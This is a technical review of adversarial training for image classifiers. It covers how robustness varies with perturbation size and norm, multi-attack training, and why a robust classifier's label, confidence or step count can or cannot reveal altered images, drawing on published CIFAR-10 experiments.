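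Training at one ε provides no guarantee at a larger one, because the attacker can then use changes that training never covered. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with MSD, a method that uses several norms at once. Under L∞ PGD, the network's accuracy was 57.1% at 6/255, 48.7% at 8/255 and 40.0% at 10/255, a loss of more than four points for each additional 1/255. A straight line through these figures reaches zero at about 19/255. The decline may slow before that point, but accuracy does eventually reach zero. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested eight CIFAR-10 models, including ones trained with PGD and TRADES, and iterative attacks reduced their accuracy to zero as ε grew. A network trained for 8/255 has little or no accuracy left at 32/255.

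Training for the larger limit recovers some of this accuracy but gives up a lot on clean images. The networks below trained with N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, each at the limit used to test it, and faced 50-step PGD:

| ε in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 48.1% |
| 12/255 | 71.5% | 36.4% |
| 16/255 | 63.2% | 27.7% |
| 20/255 | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| 24/255 | 40.2% | 15.3% |

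If the trend continued to 32/255, accuracy under attack would be close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Training for a larger limit than the test uses doesn't help much either. An N-FGSM network trained at 12/255 and tested at 8/255 gained two points of accuracy under attack but lost nine on clean images. One trained at 16/255 did worse on both.

The same decline appears on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the method in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), which was designed for large limits, kept about 27% accuracy at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255. On ImageNet, the one-step networks in *Fast is better than free* kept 43.4% at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255, again with each network trained for its own limit.

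Larger limits also make catastrophic overfitting more likely. Plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 gave 54.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 6/255 and 0% at 8/255. N-FGSM worked at its default settings up to 14/255 but needed twice the noise at 16/255. At that limit, *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports 16.7% accuracy under PGD for FGSM with a random start, 19.3% for its own one-step method and 28.9% for GradAlign. It also questions whether 16/255 is a fair test, since changes of that size can alter what some images show. Bartoldson and colleagues found that this happened to about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images even at 8/255, so some of the errors counted at large limits are on images that a classifier should no longer give their original label.

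### Other norms

Scionis and colleagues found that a network trained for L∞ can keep much of its accuracy under L2 attacks and still lose nearly all of it under L1 attacks. The changes that each norm permits help explain the difference. L∞ training at 8/255 covers changes of up to 8 levels to every pixel value. A common L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attack can use this to change every value by about 2.3 levels, which is well within the range covered by training, or to change a single value by 127 levels, which is not covered. A common L1 limit is 12, enough to turn 12 values from black to white. That change has an L2 length of √12, or about 3.5, which is about seven times the L2 limit. L1 attacks can therefore go much further outside the training conditions than L2 attacks.

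Resistance under different norms can also require opposite weights. The linear example used earlier had one strong feature with value $y$ and 100 weak ones with value $0.05y$. For a linear classifier the strongest attack lowers the margin by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| \;\text{ under } L_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon\max_i |w_i| \;\text{ under } L_1$$

because an L∞ attacker shifts every feature, while an L1 attacker does best by spending the whole change on the feature with the largest weight. Set the strong feature's weight to 1 and give all the weak features one common weight. With an L∞ limit of 0.1 and an L1 limit of 1.1, the margins are:

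| Weight on each weak feature | Clean | Under L∞ attack | Under L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 6 | −4.1 | 4.9 |

L∞ training produces the classifier in the first row, which an L1 attacker defeats by changing only the strong feature. The classifier with equal weights easily resists the L1 attack but fails under L∞. The classifier in the middle row withstands both attacks, but its margin under each is smaller than that of the classifier specialised for that attack. On real images, margins vary and many are small, so a reduction like this means more errors.

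### Training on several attacks

One response is to train on several kinds of attack, either by averaging their losses or by using whichever attack gives the highest loss on each image. The MSD network mentioned above shows that this can work for related norms. Its accuracy was 48.7% under L∞ attacks at 8/255 and 49.1% under L2 attacks at 1.0, twice the usual limit. Its L∞ accuracy is similar to that of networks trained on L∞ alone, so adding L2 attacks to the training apparently did little to reduce it.

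Adversarial training takes more computation with each attack added. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) used 40 PGD steps for L∞ on MNIST and 100 each for L1 and L2. Running all three on every image takes 240 steps, six times as many as L∞ alone. On CIFAR-10, averaging over attacks used so much memory that the batch size had to be halved and the number of updates doubled.

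Training on one attack after another avoids running them all at once, but each new round can undo gains from earlier rounds. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) took a CIFAR-10 network already trained against L∞ attacks, trained it for three more epochs on each of several attacks in turn, and measured how each round changed accuracy under all of them. The set included L∞, L2 and L1 attacks and distortions such as blur, fog and JPEG compression. The changes summed to −0.355, so the training reduced robustness overall. Training on L∞, L2 or L1 attacks improved resistance to most of the distortions, but training on most distortions reduced resistance to L∞, L2 and L1 attacks.

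Wang and colleagues explain this by how far the weights move. Let $g$ be the size of the gradient of the average loss over the attacks, and let ψ be the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the attack in use. Moving the weights a distance $d$ to reduce that attack's loss changes the average loss by at most about

$$-g\,d\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2$$

where λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. The average is therefore safe while $d < 2g\cos\psi/\lambda$. With $g = 1$, λ = 10 and an angle of 60 degrees, the safe distance is 0.1. As the angle approaches 90 degrees it shrinks to zero. A long run on one attack easily exceeds such a distance.

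Their method, CAS, therefore picks a single attack for each update and switches often, so the computation per update no longer grows with the number of attacks. It favours attacks whose recent use lowered the loss on the same attack or on others, but still uses the rarely chosen ones. In tests covering 21 attacks, Wang and colleagues report better overall robustness than with earlier methods that choose attacks at random.

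Better overall robustness does not guarantee high accuracy against the worst attack. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case accuracy across norms in leading CIFAR-10 models. Talluri also describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy against the worst attack was below random guessing. The strongest settings may partly explain this result. Continual robust training, a 2025 method, adds new attacks over time and uses a penalty on the logits to help the network stay resistant to earlier ones. Talluri notes that it does not guarantee robustness to kinds of attack outside its training.

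### When restored accuracy carries over

Robustness is certain to carry over only if the old limit already allowed every change the new attacker can make. A classifier that is truly robust at 8/255 under L∞ is at least as robust at 4/255. It is also robust under an L2 limit of 8/255, because no single pixel value can then change by more than 8 levels. Robustness to changes outside the old limit has to be measured separately. Even within that limit, developers can expect the published accuracy only if they train with a multi-step attack, or check one-step training against a strong PGD attack throughout. They also need to choose the final weights by accuracy on attacked images held out from training.

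## Why an adversarially trained classifier does not tell adversarial from clean inputs

Robust accuracy does not show whether anyone could tell from a classifier's label that an attack had taken place. For a classifier that adversarial training has made robust, nobody could. The argument has three premises:

1. Training assigns the same label to an original image and to every altered version of it.
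2. The loss is lowest when the classifier's label is constant within the perturbation limit.
3. A label that stays the same with or without an alteration carries no information about whether there was one.

It follows that a test which reads only the label flags altered and clean images at the same rate.

The first premise describes adversarial training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, call it the shared assumption of most existing methods and think it is too strict. The second premise follows from the loss, which is zero only if the model gives the correct label a probability of one on every permitted version of the image. Tsipras and colleagues accordingly describe robust training as building an invariance into the model. The third premise needs a short proof.

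### The proof, and how far it stretches

Let $X$ be an image from the dataset. Let $Z$ be 1 if an attacker alters it and 0 if not, and suppose that $Z$ does not depend on $X$. The classifier $f$ receives $X'$, which is $X$ when $Z = 0$ and $X + \delta$ when $Z = 1$. If the label is constant within the limit, then $f(X') = f(X)$ in both cases. A test $t$ reads the label and outputs 1 for a flag or 0 for none. Then

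$$P\big(t(f(X'))=1 \mid Z=1\big) = P\big(t(f(X))=1\big) = P\big(t(f(X'))=1 \mid Z=0\big)$$

In each equality, we replace $X'$ with $X$ because the label is constant, and drop the condition on $Z$ because $Z$ and $X$ are independent. The left side is the test's true-positive rate and the right side is its false-positive rate. They are equal for every $t$, so no label-only test does better than guessing. The proof requires only that the label be constant, so it holds even if the label is incorrect.

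The label can be evidence of an attack if attacks are not independent of the image's class. For example, if attackers alter only pictures of trucks, an image labeled "truck" is more likely to have been altered than one with another label. But this evidence depends on knowing which pictures attackers target, and the classifier still gives clean and altered trucks the same label.

Real classifiers keep the same label under attack on only some images. If the attack changes the label on a share $s$ of the images, the rates at which the test flags attacked and clean images can differ by at most $s$, because the test gives the same result before and after the attack on all the others. The difference is usually smaller because some changes cancel out. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 clean images correctly, 100 in each of ten classes, and an attack turns 40 cats into "dog" and 30 dogs into "cat".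 The attack changes 7% of the labels, but the number of images labelled "dog" rises only from 100 to 110. A test that flags every "dog" therefore flags 11% of the attacked images and 10% of the clean ones.

The label of an undefended classifier is a poor indicator of an attack for the same reason, even though an attack changes nearly all of its labels. Someone who sees the label "dog" does not know that the classifier would have labeled the original picture "cat". Adversarial training therefore does not make attacks harder to detect from the label.

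Wang and colleagues question whether classifiers can meet the same-label target. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with four different methods and attacked each version with ten-step PGD. On more than 80% of the test images, the attack either fooled all four versions or failed against all four, and they report that up to 40% of the altered images are always misclassified. They conclude that the target is at fault. But the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, which was also trained towards a single label, fails on only 26% of images under the stronger AutoAttack. At least some of the images that were always misclassified therefore needed a larger network or more data rather than a different target. Wang and colleagues propose adding a "dummy" class for each original class, to which altered images can be assigned. The classifier's raw output would then depend on whether the image had been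 altered. This fits the argument above that the information disappears because clean and altered images share a label, not because the network trains on altered images.

### The linear example as a detection problem

In the linear example used earlier, adversarial training put all the weight on the one strong feature and none on the 100 weak ones. An attack's changes to the weak features therefore don't affect the classifier's score. The strongest attack lowers the score (multiplied by the label) only from 1 to 0.9, so the answer stays correct.

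In data this uniform, a score of 0.9 would reveal the attack, because no clean input has that score. But real inputs vary. If we add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every feature, clean scores spread around 1 and attacked scores spread around 0.9, so the two groups overlap heavily. A detector that flags low scores then has an AUC of about 0.64, and with a threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs, it catches only 13% of attacked ones.

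The weak features can reveal much more if the attack was computed on an undefended classifier. Such a classifier uses the weak features, so the attack shifts each of them from $0.05y$ to $-0.05y$. If the attacker replays that input against the adversarially trained classifier, the label stays correct, but the weak features point to the opposite label. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.02, because the noise in 100 features mostly cancels. A separate detector that compares the sign of this average with the classifier's label would flag 99.4% of the replayed inputs and 0.6% of the clean ones. It would also work for attacks computed on other undefended classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues point out that ordinary training on the same kind of data always leads to reliance on the weak features, which may be why attacks transfer between models.

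An FGSM or BIM attack computed on the trained classifier does not change the weak features, because their weights are zero and the loss therefore has zero gradient along them. The only change is the shift from 1 to 0.9. The detector that was almost perfect against replayed inputs flags these inputs at the same rate as clean ones.

Even against replayed inputs, the detector reads features that the trained classifier ignores. Adversarial training did not supply it.

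### Does confidence give the attack away?

The proof covers only tests that use the label alone. Classifiers also return a probability for each label, and the highest probability, called the confidence, might fall under attack even when the label stays the same. If every probability were constant within the limit, the same proof would apply to confidence. The penalty in TRADES pushes the network towards this. Plain PGD training does not, because it lowers the loss on the altered version without limiting how much more confident the network is on the clean one. Whether confidence reveals an attack therefore has to be measured.

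One difficulty is the low confidence that Salvatore and colleagues found in robust networks, only 60–70% even on clean CIFAR-10 images that they label correctly. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, derive this effect for two classes, A and B. Suppose that a share $z$ of the images that look like a given one belong to class A. Ordinary training does best by giving A the probability $z$. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by β. If the network gives A the probability α on the clean image, the expected loss under attack is

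$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

and it is smallest at

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

which is closer to one half than $z$ is. With $z = 0.95$ and β = 0.2, the network gives the clean image 0.77 instead of 0.95, and the attack reduces this to 0.57. But a clean image that is truly ambiguous, with $z = 0.62$, also gets 0.57. A detector that flags low confidence cannot separate the attacked clear picture from the untouched unclear one. The derivation treats β as fixed, whereas in a real network it depends on the image and changes during training.

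Ledda and colleagues also measured 15 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. On clean images, accuracy exceeded average confidence by 9 to 39 percentage points in all but one. For the 2023 model with 93.25% clean accuracy, the gap was 27 points, which implies an average confidence of about 66%. They then attacked the models by trying to raise their confidence without changing the predicted label. In 14 of the models, this narrowed the gap by only 7 to 15 points. (The remaining model probably has masked gradients.) They present this small change as a benefit of adversarial training, since an attacker has trouble manipulating the model's confidence. For a detector it is a drawback, because if an attack barely changes confidence, confidence is weak evidence of whether an input was attacked.

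*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) reports more encouraging figures from a comparison of 71 robust models with ordinarily trained versions of the same architectures. Under PGD, the confidence of two robust CIFAR-10 models separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.96. The corresponding ordinary networks scored 0.09 and 0.28, and values below 0.5 mean that they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

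The AUC of 0.96 measures how well right answers are separated from wrong ones, not clean images from altered ones, so altered images that keep their correct label do not count as cases to catch. If an attack fools a classifier on half the images and the other half look just like clean ones, the AUC for detecting all altered images is the average of 0.96 and 0.5, or 0.73. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because attacks also lower the classifier's confidence on many images it still labels correctly.

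The attacks in that comparison were not trying to look confident, either. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, gave confidence a harder test. They start from a proof that adversarial training discourages confident mistakes. If a wrong label has a probability of at least $p$ on some permitted version of an image, the correct label has at most $1-p$, so the worst-case loss on that image is at least $-\log(1-p)$. If the average worst-case loss is $r$, the share of such images can be at most

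$$\frac{r}{-\log(1-p)}$$

For $r = 0.5$, at most 72% of images have a version to which the classifier gives a wrong label with a probability of 50% or more. This limit falls to 22% for a probability of 90% or more, and to 11% for 99% or more. The guarantee is strong only for very confident errors, or for a classifier that already has a very low loss under attack.

Wu and colleagues then attacked the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. They took 1,000 images that it labelled correctly and searched for the wrong answer with the highest possible confidence. The defence rejected any image with confidence below 0.9. The rates in the last two columns follow from their counts:

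| Limit on each pixel value (0-to-1 scale) | Images the attack turned wrong | Of these, rejected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11.0% | 80% | 13% |
| 0.015 | 14.0% | 61% | 10% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 14% | 10% |

At a third of the training limit, confidence is a useful detector of successful attacks. Near the full limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, it is barely better than rejecting images at random. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 catches more than half of the successful attacks at a perturbation size of 0.030, but also rejects almost a quarter of the clean images. This network is unusually confident for a robust one: about 90% of the clean images it classifies correctly score above 0.9. On a newer network with a typical confidence of 60–70%, the same threshold would reject most clean images.

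Confidence is also a poor way to find the classifier's errors when every image is under attack. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 that labelled 53.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under ten-step PGD. They set a confidence threshold that rejected at most 5% of the correct answers, and accuracy on the remaining images rose only to 57.2%. If the threshold rejected exactly 5% of the correct answers, it removed about 18% of the errors. A threshold on the probability of the true label would have raised accuracy to 88.8%, but the true label is not known in use.

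Grabinski and colleagues found that under the gradient-free Square Attack, confidence was almost as good a guide to errors in ordinary networks as in robust ones. They suspect that robust models have overfitted to gradient attacks. A simpler explanation may be enough. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, when the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the right one, so confidence is low in any network. An attacker who continued past that point would remove the signal.

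### The altered image is still different

A second objection is that the argument concerns only the classifier's answer. The altered image also differs from the original in its pixels and in the values it produces in the network's inner layers, and the proof does not rule out a detector that uses them.

In ordinary networks these differences are large. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 undefended CIFAR-10 models with PGD at 8/255. These scores separated clean images from attacked ones as follows:

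| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.02 |
| Distance of inner-layer values from those typical of the classes | 0.88 |
| Movement of inner-layer values when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or otherwise changed | 0.89 |

The first AUC is so far below 0.5 that the opposite rule, flagging unusually high confidence, would have scored 0.98. But that rule relies on PGD continuing to raise the loss long after the label has changed, and an attacker could stop earlier. Detectors that use more than confidence are also vulnerable, to some degree, to attackers who adapt. Kalita and Singh's detector checks whether small changes to the image alter the prediction. When they modified the attack to evade it as well, the detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, and 86% of attacks still succeeded. When they pushed the AUC down to 0.05, only 9% of attacks succeeded.

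These results are for undefended networks, where an attack has to change the inner layers' values enough to change the label. Raghuram and colleagues' detector relies on this change. At each layer, it finds the clean images whose inner values are closest to those of the new image and counts their classes. If the network labels the image "truck" but its neighbours in the earlier layers are mostly cats, the image is suspicious. Adversarial training increases the share of altered images that keep their label, so this type of detector has fewer such conflicts to find. Other differences between clean and altered images may remain in the inner layers, since the training loss depends only on the final output.

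The objection is therefore correct, but it concerns a different system, a classifier with a detector attached. Such a system may recognise altered images, but its success depends on the detector and its resistance to an attacker who knows about it.

### Is the missing flag a defect?

Pang and colleagues argue that a defence should reject images that the classifier is likely to get wrong, whatever the cause, instead of trying to flag adversarial inputs. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly labels 53.6% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10. A perfect detector of adversarial inputs would reject those images along with the rest of the attacked ones, and would accept every clean image that the network gets wrong.

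This is convincing if the only aim is to label the image at hand correctly, but a flag on a correctly labelled image can be useful in other ways, such as warning that someone is attacking the system. An attacker without the network's weights cannot check in advance which images will work, and so has to submit some that fail. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with images computed on a separately trained copy, nearly three altered images kept their correct label for each one that lost it. Flagging those failures could reveal the attack before it succeeds, or identify the account responsible. Flags would help less against an attacker who has the weights, because that attacker can test every image privately and submit only those that work.

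Flagging altered images also matters when they will be reused, because a correct label from a robust classifier doesn't show that an image was altered. The image may still fool an ordinary classifier that receives it next, and a company collecting images for later training may want to exclude it.

Flagging adversarial inputs is most clearly needed where the label is wrong. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Out of 100 images, it gets about 6 wrong without any attack and still labels about 74 correctly under AutoAttack. An attacker can make it mislabel the other 20, and it then returns an ordinary label with no flag. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' human check, up to 7 of those 20 may no longer show what their original label says, and a flag would be useful for those too.

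The corresponding number for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model is 43 in 100. Better training has thus more than halved the number of correctly classified images that an attacker can make the model misclassify, but the label does not show which images those are.

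## Experiments that add a test for adversarial inputs

When clean and altered images get the same label, the label can't be used to tell them apart, so a detector needs another signal. Researchers have tried a separate network, extra labels, the classifier's confidence, the effort needed to change its answer, and disagreement between two classifiers. Most worked with ordinary classifiers or changed the training target. Only one experiment below tests a detector on a classifier that had standard PGD training.

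### A separate clean-or-adversarial classifier

The most direct approach leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to distinguish clean images from altered ones. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained an ordinary classifier, altered its training images with FGSM, and trained a second network on the originals, labelled 0, and the altered versions, labelled 1. The second network was more than 99% accurate on test images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Because it does not use the classifier's label, such a network could also run beside an adversarially trained classifier, but the altered images in this experiment all came from attacks on an ordinary one.

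The accuracy did not survive a change in ε. This is a CIFAR-10 detector trained at ε = 0.03, or about 8/255:

| ε used by the attacker | Altered images flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

The detector flagged only 0.04% of clean images, which would make it very useful against an attacker who uses the expected ε. But an attacker who changes each pixel value by two or three levels instead of eight evades it almost every time. The detector probably learned to recognise FGSM's regular pattern only at the size it trained on. Gong and colleagues observed that accuracy on altered images was always close to either 100% or 0%, which fits this explanation.

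Changing the attack had a similar effect. JSMA alters one pixel at a time and leaves most of the image unchanged. A detector trained on FGSM images did poorly on JSMA images, and vice versa. Training on both restored accuracy to above 99% on each, so the detector could learn each attack it was shown but did not learn what they have in common.

Gong and colleagues then attacked the detector itself, again with gradient-sign steps. It still flagged every altered image, and they concluded that it was hard to evade. But the test was easy, because the attack added a second pattern of the type the detector had learned to flag. A harder test would take many small steps and check after each one whether the image fools both the classifier and the detector.

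### Extra labels for altered images

Another option is to give the classifier a second label for each class, to be used for altered images. A network with ten classes then has twenty outputs, including "cat" for clean pictures of cats and "cat 2" for altered ones. The network can treat clean and altered images differently, and a fixed rule turns both labels into "cat" before the user sees the answer.

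Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, combines the two outputs by adding them. With $k$ classes and $s_i$ for the network's probability for output $i$, the final probability of class $i$ is

$$y_i = s_i + s_{i+k}$$

If the network gives 0.50 to "cat" and 0.42 to "cat 2", the user sees "cat" with 0.92.

The defender chooses which images get the extra label based on the attack they expect. For attacks that look for the smallest possible change, such as DeepFool, Lindqvist attaches it to exact copies of the clean images. The network sees each picture equally often under both labels, so its best answer is to split the probability evenly, and a negligible change is enough to tip it from "cat" to "cat 2". According to Lindqvist, the attack stops at that change, and summing the two labels then restores the answer "cat". A small CIFAR-10 network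 trained this way kept 86.6% accuracy under DeepFool, compared with 8.6% for an ordinary network. An attacker who counts only a change in the summed answer as a success would continue past "cat 2". The extra label also can't identify adversarial inputs in this version, because training attaches it to clean images.

For PGD, Lindqvist attaches the extra label to the altered images, so the label could in principle mark an attack. But the network with this label was only 7.1% accurate under PGD, below the ordinary network's 10.9%. Lindqvist's adversarially trained network scored 76.2% under the same attack, but that figure is also unreliable. PGD images computed on the ordinary network lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 10.0%, which is a sign of masked gradients.

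Lindqvist also tried an attack meant to be adaptive, computed on the network without its summing layer. Target Training kept 76.3% accuracy under the PGD version. This attack was therefore far weaker than the plain one, so resisting it is not evidence of robustness.

DUCAT, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also doubles the number of classes, by adding a dummy for each original class, but uses a different rule. It takes the highest of the twenty outputs and, if that is a dummy class, replaces it with its original class. The training labels are also softer. A clean image of a cat has targets of 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for its dummy, while an attacked one has a target of 1 for the dummy. Training starts with ordinary PGD images and benign labels, and switches to these targets only for about the last 25 of 130 epochs on CIFAR-10.

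Wang and colleagues first tried a strict version, in which clean images belonged entirely to the original classes and attacked images entirely to the dummies. It was very accurate on clean images and under ten-step PGD, but collapsed under AutoAttack. Like Gong and colleagues' detector, it had learned to recognise one attack. The softer labels reduced this problem:

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ε = 8/255 | PGD training | With dummy classes |
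|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.9% | 88.8% |
| PGD, any wrong label | 51.8% | 65.1% |
| AutoAttack | 46.7% | 58.6% |
| PGD towards a randomly chosen original class | 73.0% | 70.2% |

The last row suggests that the 12-point gain under AutoAttack would not hold against every attacker. Wang and colleagues explain that a picture's own dummy class is the easiest target, so an attack that accepts any new output tends to produce that class, and the final rule then restores the benign label. When the attack had to target a particular original class, the dummy classes no longer helped. Averaged over the four training methods they tested, accuracy under this attack was 72.6% without dummy classes and 72.5% with them. These figures are all high because the target was chosen at random, which makes the attack weak. An attacker could instead try every wrong class in turn and keep whichever works.

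Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the network's weights but does not know which dummy belongs to which class. However, an attacker with the weights can easily work this out. The network learns to give the cat class's dummy about a quarter of the probability on clean images of cats, so running a few of these images through the network and finding the second-highest output identifies that dummy.

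Dummy classes could serve as a flag more naturally than Target Training's extra labels. If the network met its training targets exactly, it would assign every clean image to an original class and every attacked image to a dummy class, and Wang and colleagues describe a dummy prediction as a sign of a possible attack. They also stress that neither set of classes has to be purely clean or purely adversarial. They evaluate the method by its accuracy after the final rule, and that accuracy is the same whether an image is assigned to "cat" or to its dummy. Evaluating the method as a detector would require measuring the share of attacked images and the share of clean images assigned to dummy classes. An attacker who knows the rule would also aim for a wrong original class, which would avoid both the correct label and the flag.

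### Low confidence as the training target

After ordinary adversarial training, low confidence is only a weak sign that an image is adversarial, partly because the network is trained to label an attacked image of a cat "cat" with full confidence. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) instead train the network to be less confident the further an attack has moved the image from the original, and then reject images with low confidence.

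For $K$ classes and a change δ, the target probabilities are

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

where onehot($y$) puts all the probability on the correct label, and ρ controls how quickly the target flattens. With ten classes, ε = 8/255 and ρ = 10, a value that Stutz and colleagues use as an illustration, the targets are:

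| Largest change to any pixel value | λ | Target for the correct label | Target for each other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 level | 0.263 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 4 levels | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 levels | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When an image is altered by the maximum allowed amount, its training target no longer indicates the correct label. CCAT therefore trains the network to make strongly altered images detectable as adversarial rather than to label them correctly. The network still has to learn the classes, because half of each batch is clean images with their normal labels.

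The attack used in training changes too. PGD usually lowers the probability of the correct label, but an attacker facing a confidence threshold needs a wrong answer that looks confident. CCAT therefore trains against an attack that searches for the highest probability of any wrong label:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x+\delta)$$

Here $f_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$.

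Stutz and colleagues choose low confidence because it should extend more sensibly beyond the limit used in training. Training a network to label every permitted version of a cat "cat" does not specify what it should output for images just outside the limit. If the network's confidence has instead fallen to one in ten at the limit, it should stay low further out, unless the image starts to resemble a real member of some class. If this holds, the system should also reject images produced by an attack under another norm or with a larger ε.

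A theoretical example in the CCAT paper shows another advantage of the method. Suppose a dataset contains only two images, exactly ε apart and with different labels, and the first makes up 30% of the data. Each image is a permitted altered version of the other, so adversarial training assigns both labels to the same point. Its lowest possible error is 30%, reached by favouring the more common image, and mixing in clean images does not change this. Under CCAT, the target for each image's altered version is one half for each label. That target does not contradict the other image's clean label, so the classifier can get both images right. Real datasets rarely contain such pairs at the usual ε, but the same conflict may be one reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

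Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the network labels correctly. They then ran seven attacks for each of four norms, all designed to raise confidence in a wrong label, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image. After training on L∞ attacks alone, CCAT was more robust to attacks in other norms and to larger perturbations than PGD training, TRADES and two existing detectors, and it kept more clean accuracy than adversarial training.

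These are good tests, since the attacks took account of the rejection rule. But their measure of robustness is more generous than robust accuracy, because it counts an altered image of a cat as a success if the system rejects it, even though the system never labels it "cat". CCAT's rejection rule is also not specific to attacks. It helps with images degraded by noise or blur, so a rejected image may be a poor photograph that nobody tampered with.

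### Counting the steps needed to change the label

Many attacks stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, which leaves the altered image just across a decision boundary. A small further change will usually move it back. Clean images tend to lie further from a boundary. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to test for adversarial inputs. The defender attacks every incoming image, counts the steps until the label changes, and flags the image if the count is too low.

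They first checked the idea with CLEVER, a method that estimates how small a change could alter an image's label. For 100 images per dataset, the average estimates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Images | CLEVER score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.385 |
| Altered by FGSM | 0.274 |
| Altered by BIM | 0.033 |
| Altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.0005 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a very small change that fools the classifier, so its images end up almost exactly on the decision boundary. FGSM always takes its full step, so its images can land well beyond the boundary, and their score was not clearly different from the score for clean images.

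CLEVER took about 19 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, which is far too slow for a detector. The number of attack steps is a cheaper substitute. If α is the number of steps for a new image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for clean images, the score is

$$z = \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma}$$

and the detector flags images with $z$ below −1.28, which corresponds to about 10% of clean images. If clean images needed 65 steps on average with a standard deviation of 25, the detector would flag everything that needed fewer than 33. Setting the threshold this way requires no adversarial images, so the detector does not depend on examples of a particular attack in the way that Gong and colleagues' network does.

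On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a BIM attack used for detection needed an average of 14 queries to change the label of an adversarial image and 65 to change the label of a clean one. With a threshold of 35 queries, it caught 93% of the adversarial images, but the comparison allowed it to flag up to 26% of the clean ones. The journal version, *Attack as Detection*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, reports on a stricter detector that combines four attacks and flags an image if at least two of them succeed too quickly. On CIFAR-10, this detector flagged 9.8% of clean images. It caught 98.5% of DeepFool images and 98.2% of JSMA images, but only 78.9% of Carlini–Wagner images and 70.8% of FGSM images.

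Detection also depends on the classifier. When the detector used BIM and the attacker used FGSM, the detector's AUC was 0.71 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80.3% accuracy and 0.90 for one with 90.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low AUC to the weaker classifier, because attacks also change the labels of its clean images quickly. They suggest adversarial training as one remedy.

Adversarial training should help a test that counts the steps needed to change an image's label. In an ordinary network, nearly every clean image lies within 8/255 of a decision boundary, but in Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, about 44% of test images keep their correct label throughout that range. Those images should take more steps to change, while an attack that stops at the first error still leaves its image next to the boundary.

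Zhao and colleagues tested the combination on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 1.6, which is roughly equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.03. The attack's κ setting makes it continue until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. An attacker can raise κ to evade the detector, because the resulting image is harder to change back. On an ordinary network, raising κ from 0 to 6 increased the number of steps needed to change the image back from about 1 to 24, but also doubled the size of the alteration, from 0.41 to 0.82.

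An attack with κ = 0 fooled the PGD-trained network on 72% of images, but the detector flagged all of those images. Higher values of κ made the altered images harder to flag, but also made it harder to keep the changes within the limit. Without the detector, the attack's success rate fell to 21% at κ = 10 and to zero from κ = 15. With the detector, it never exceeded 3%.

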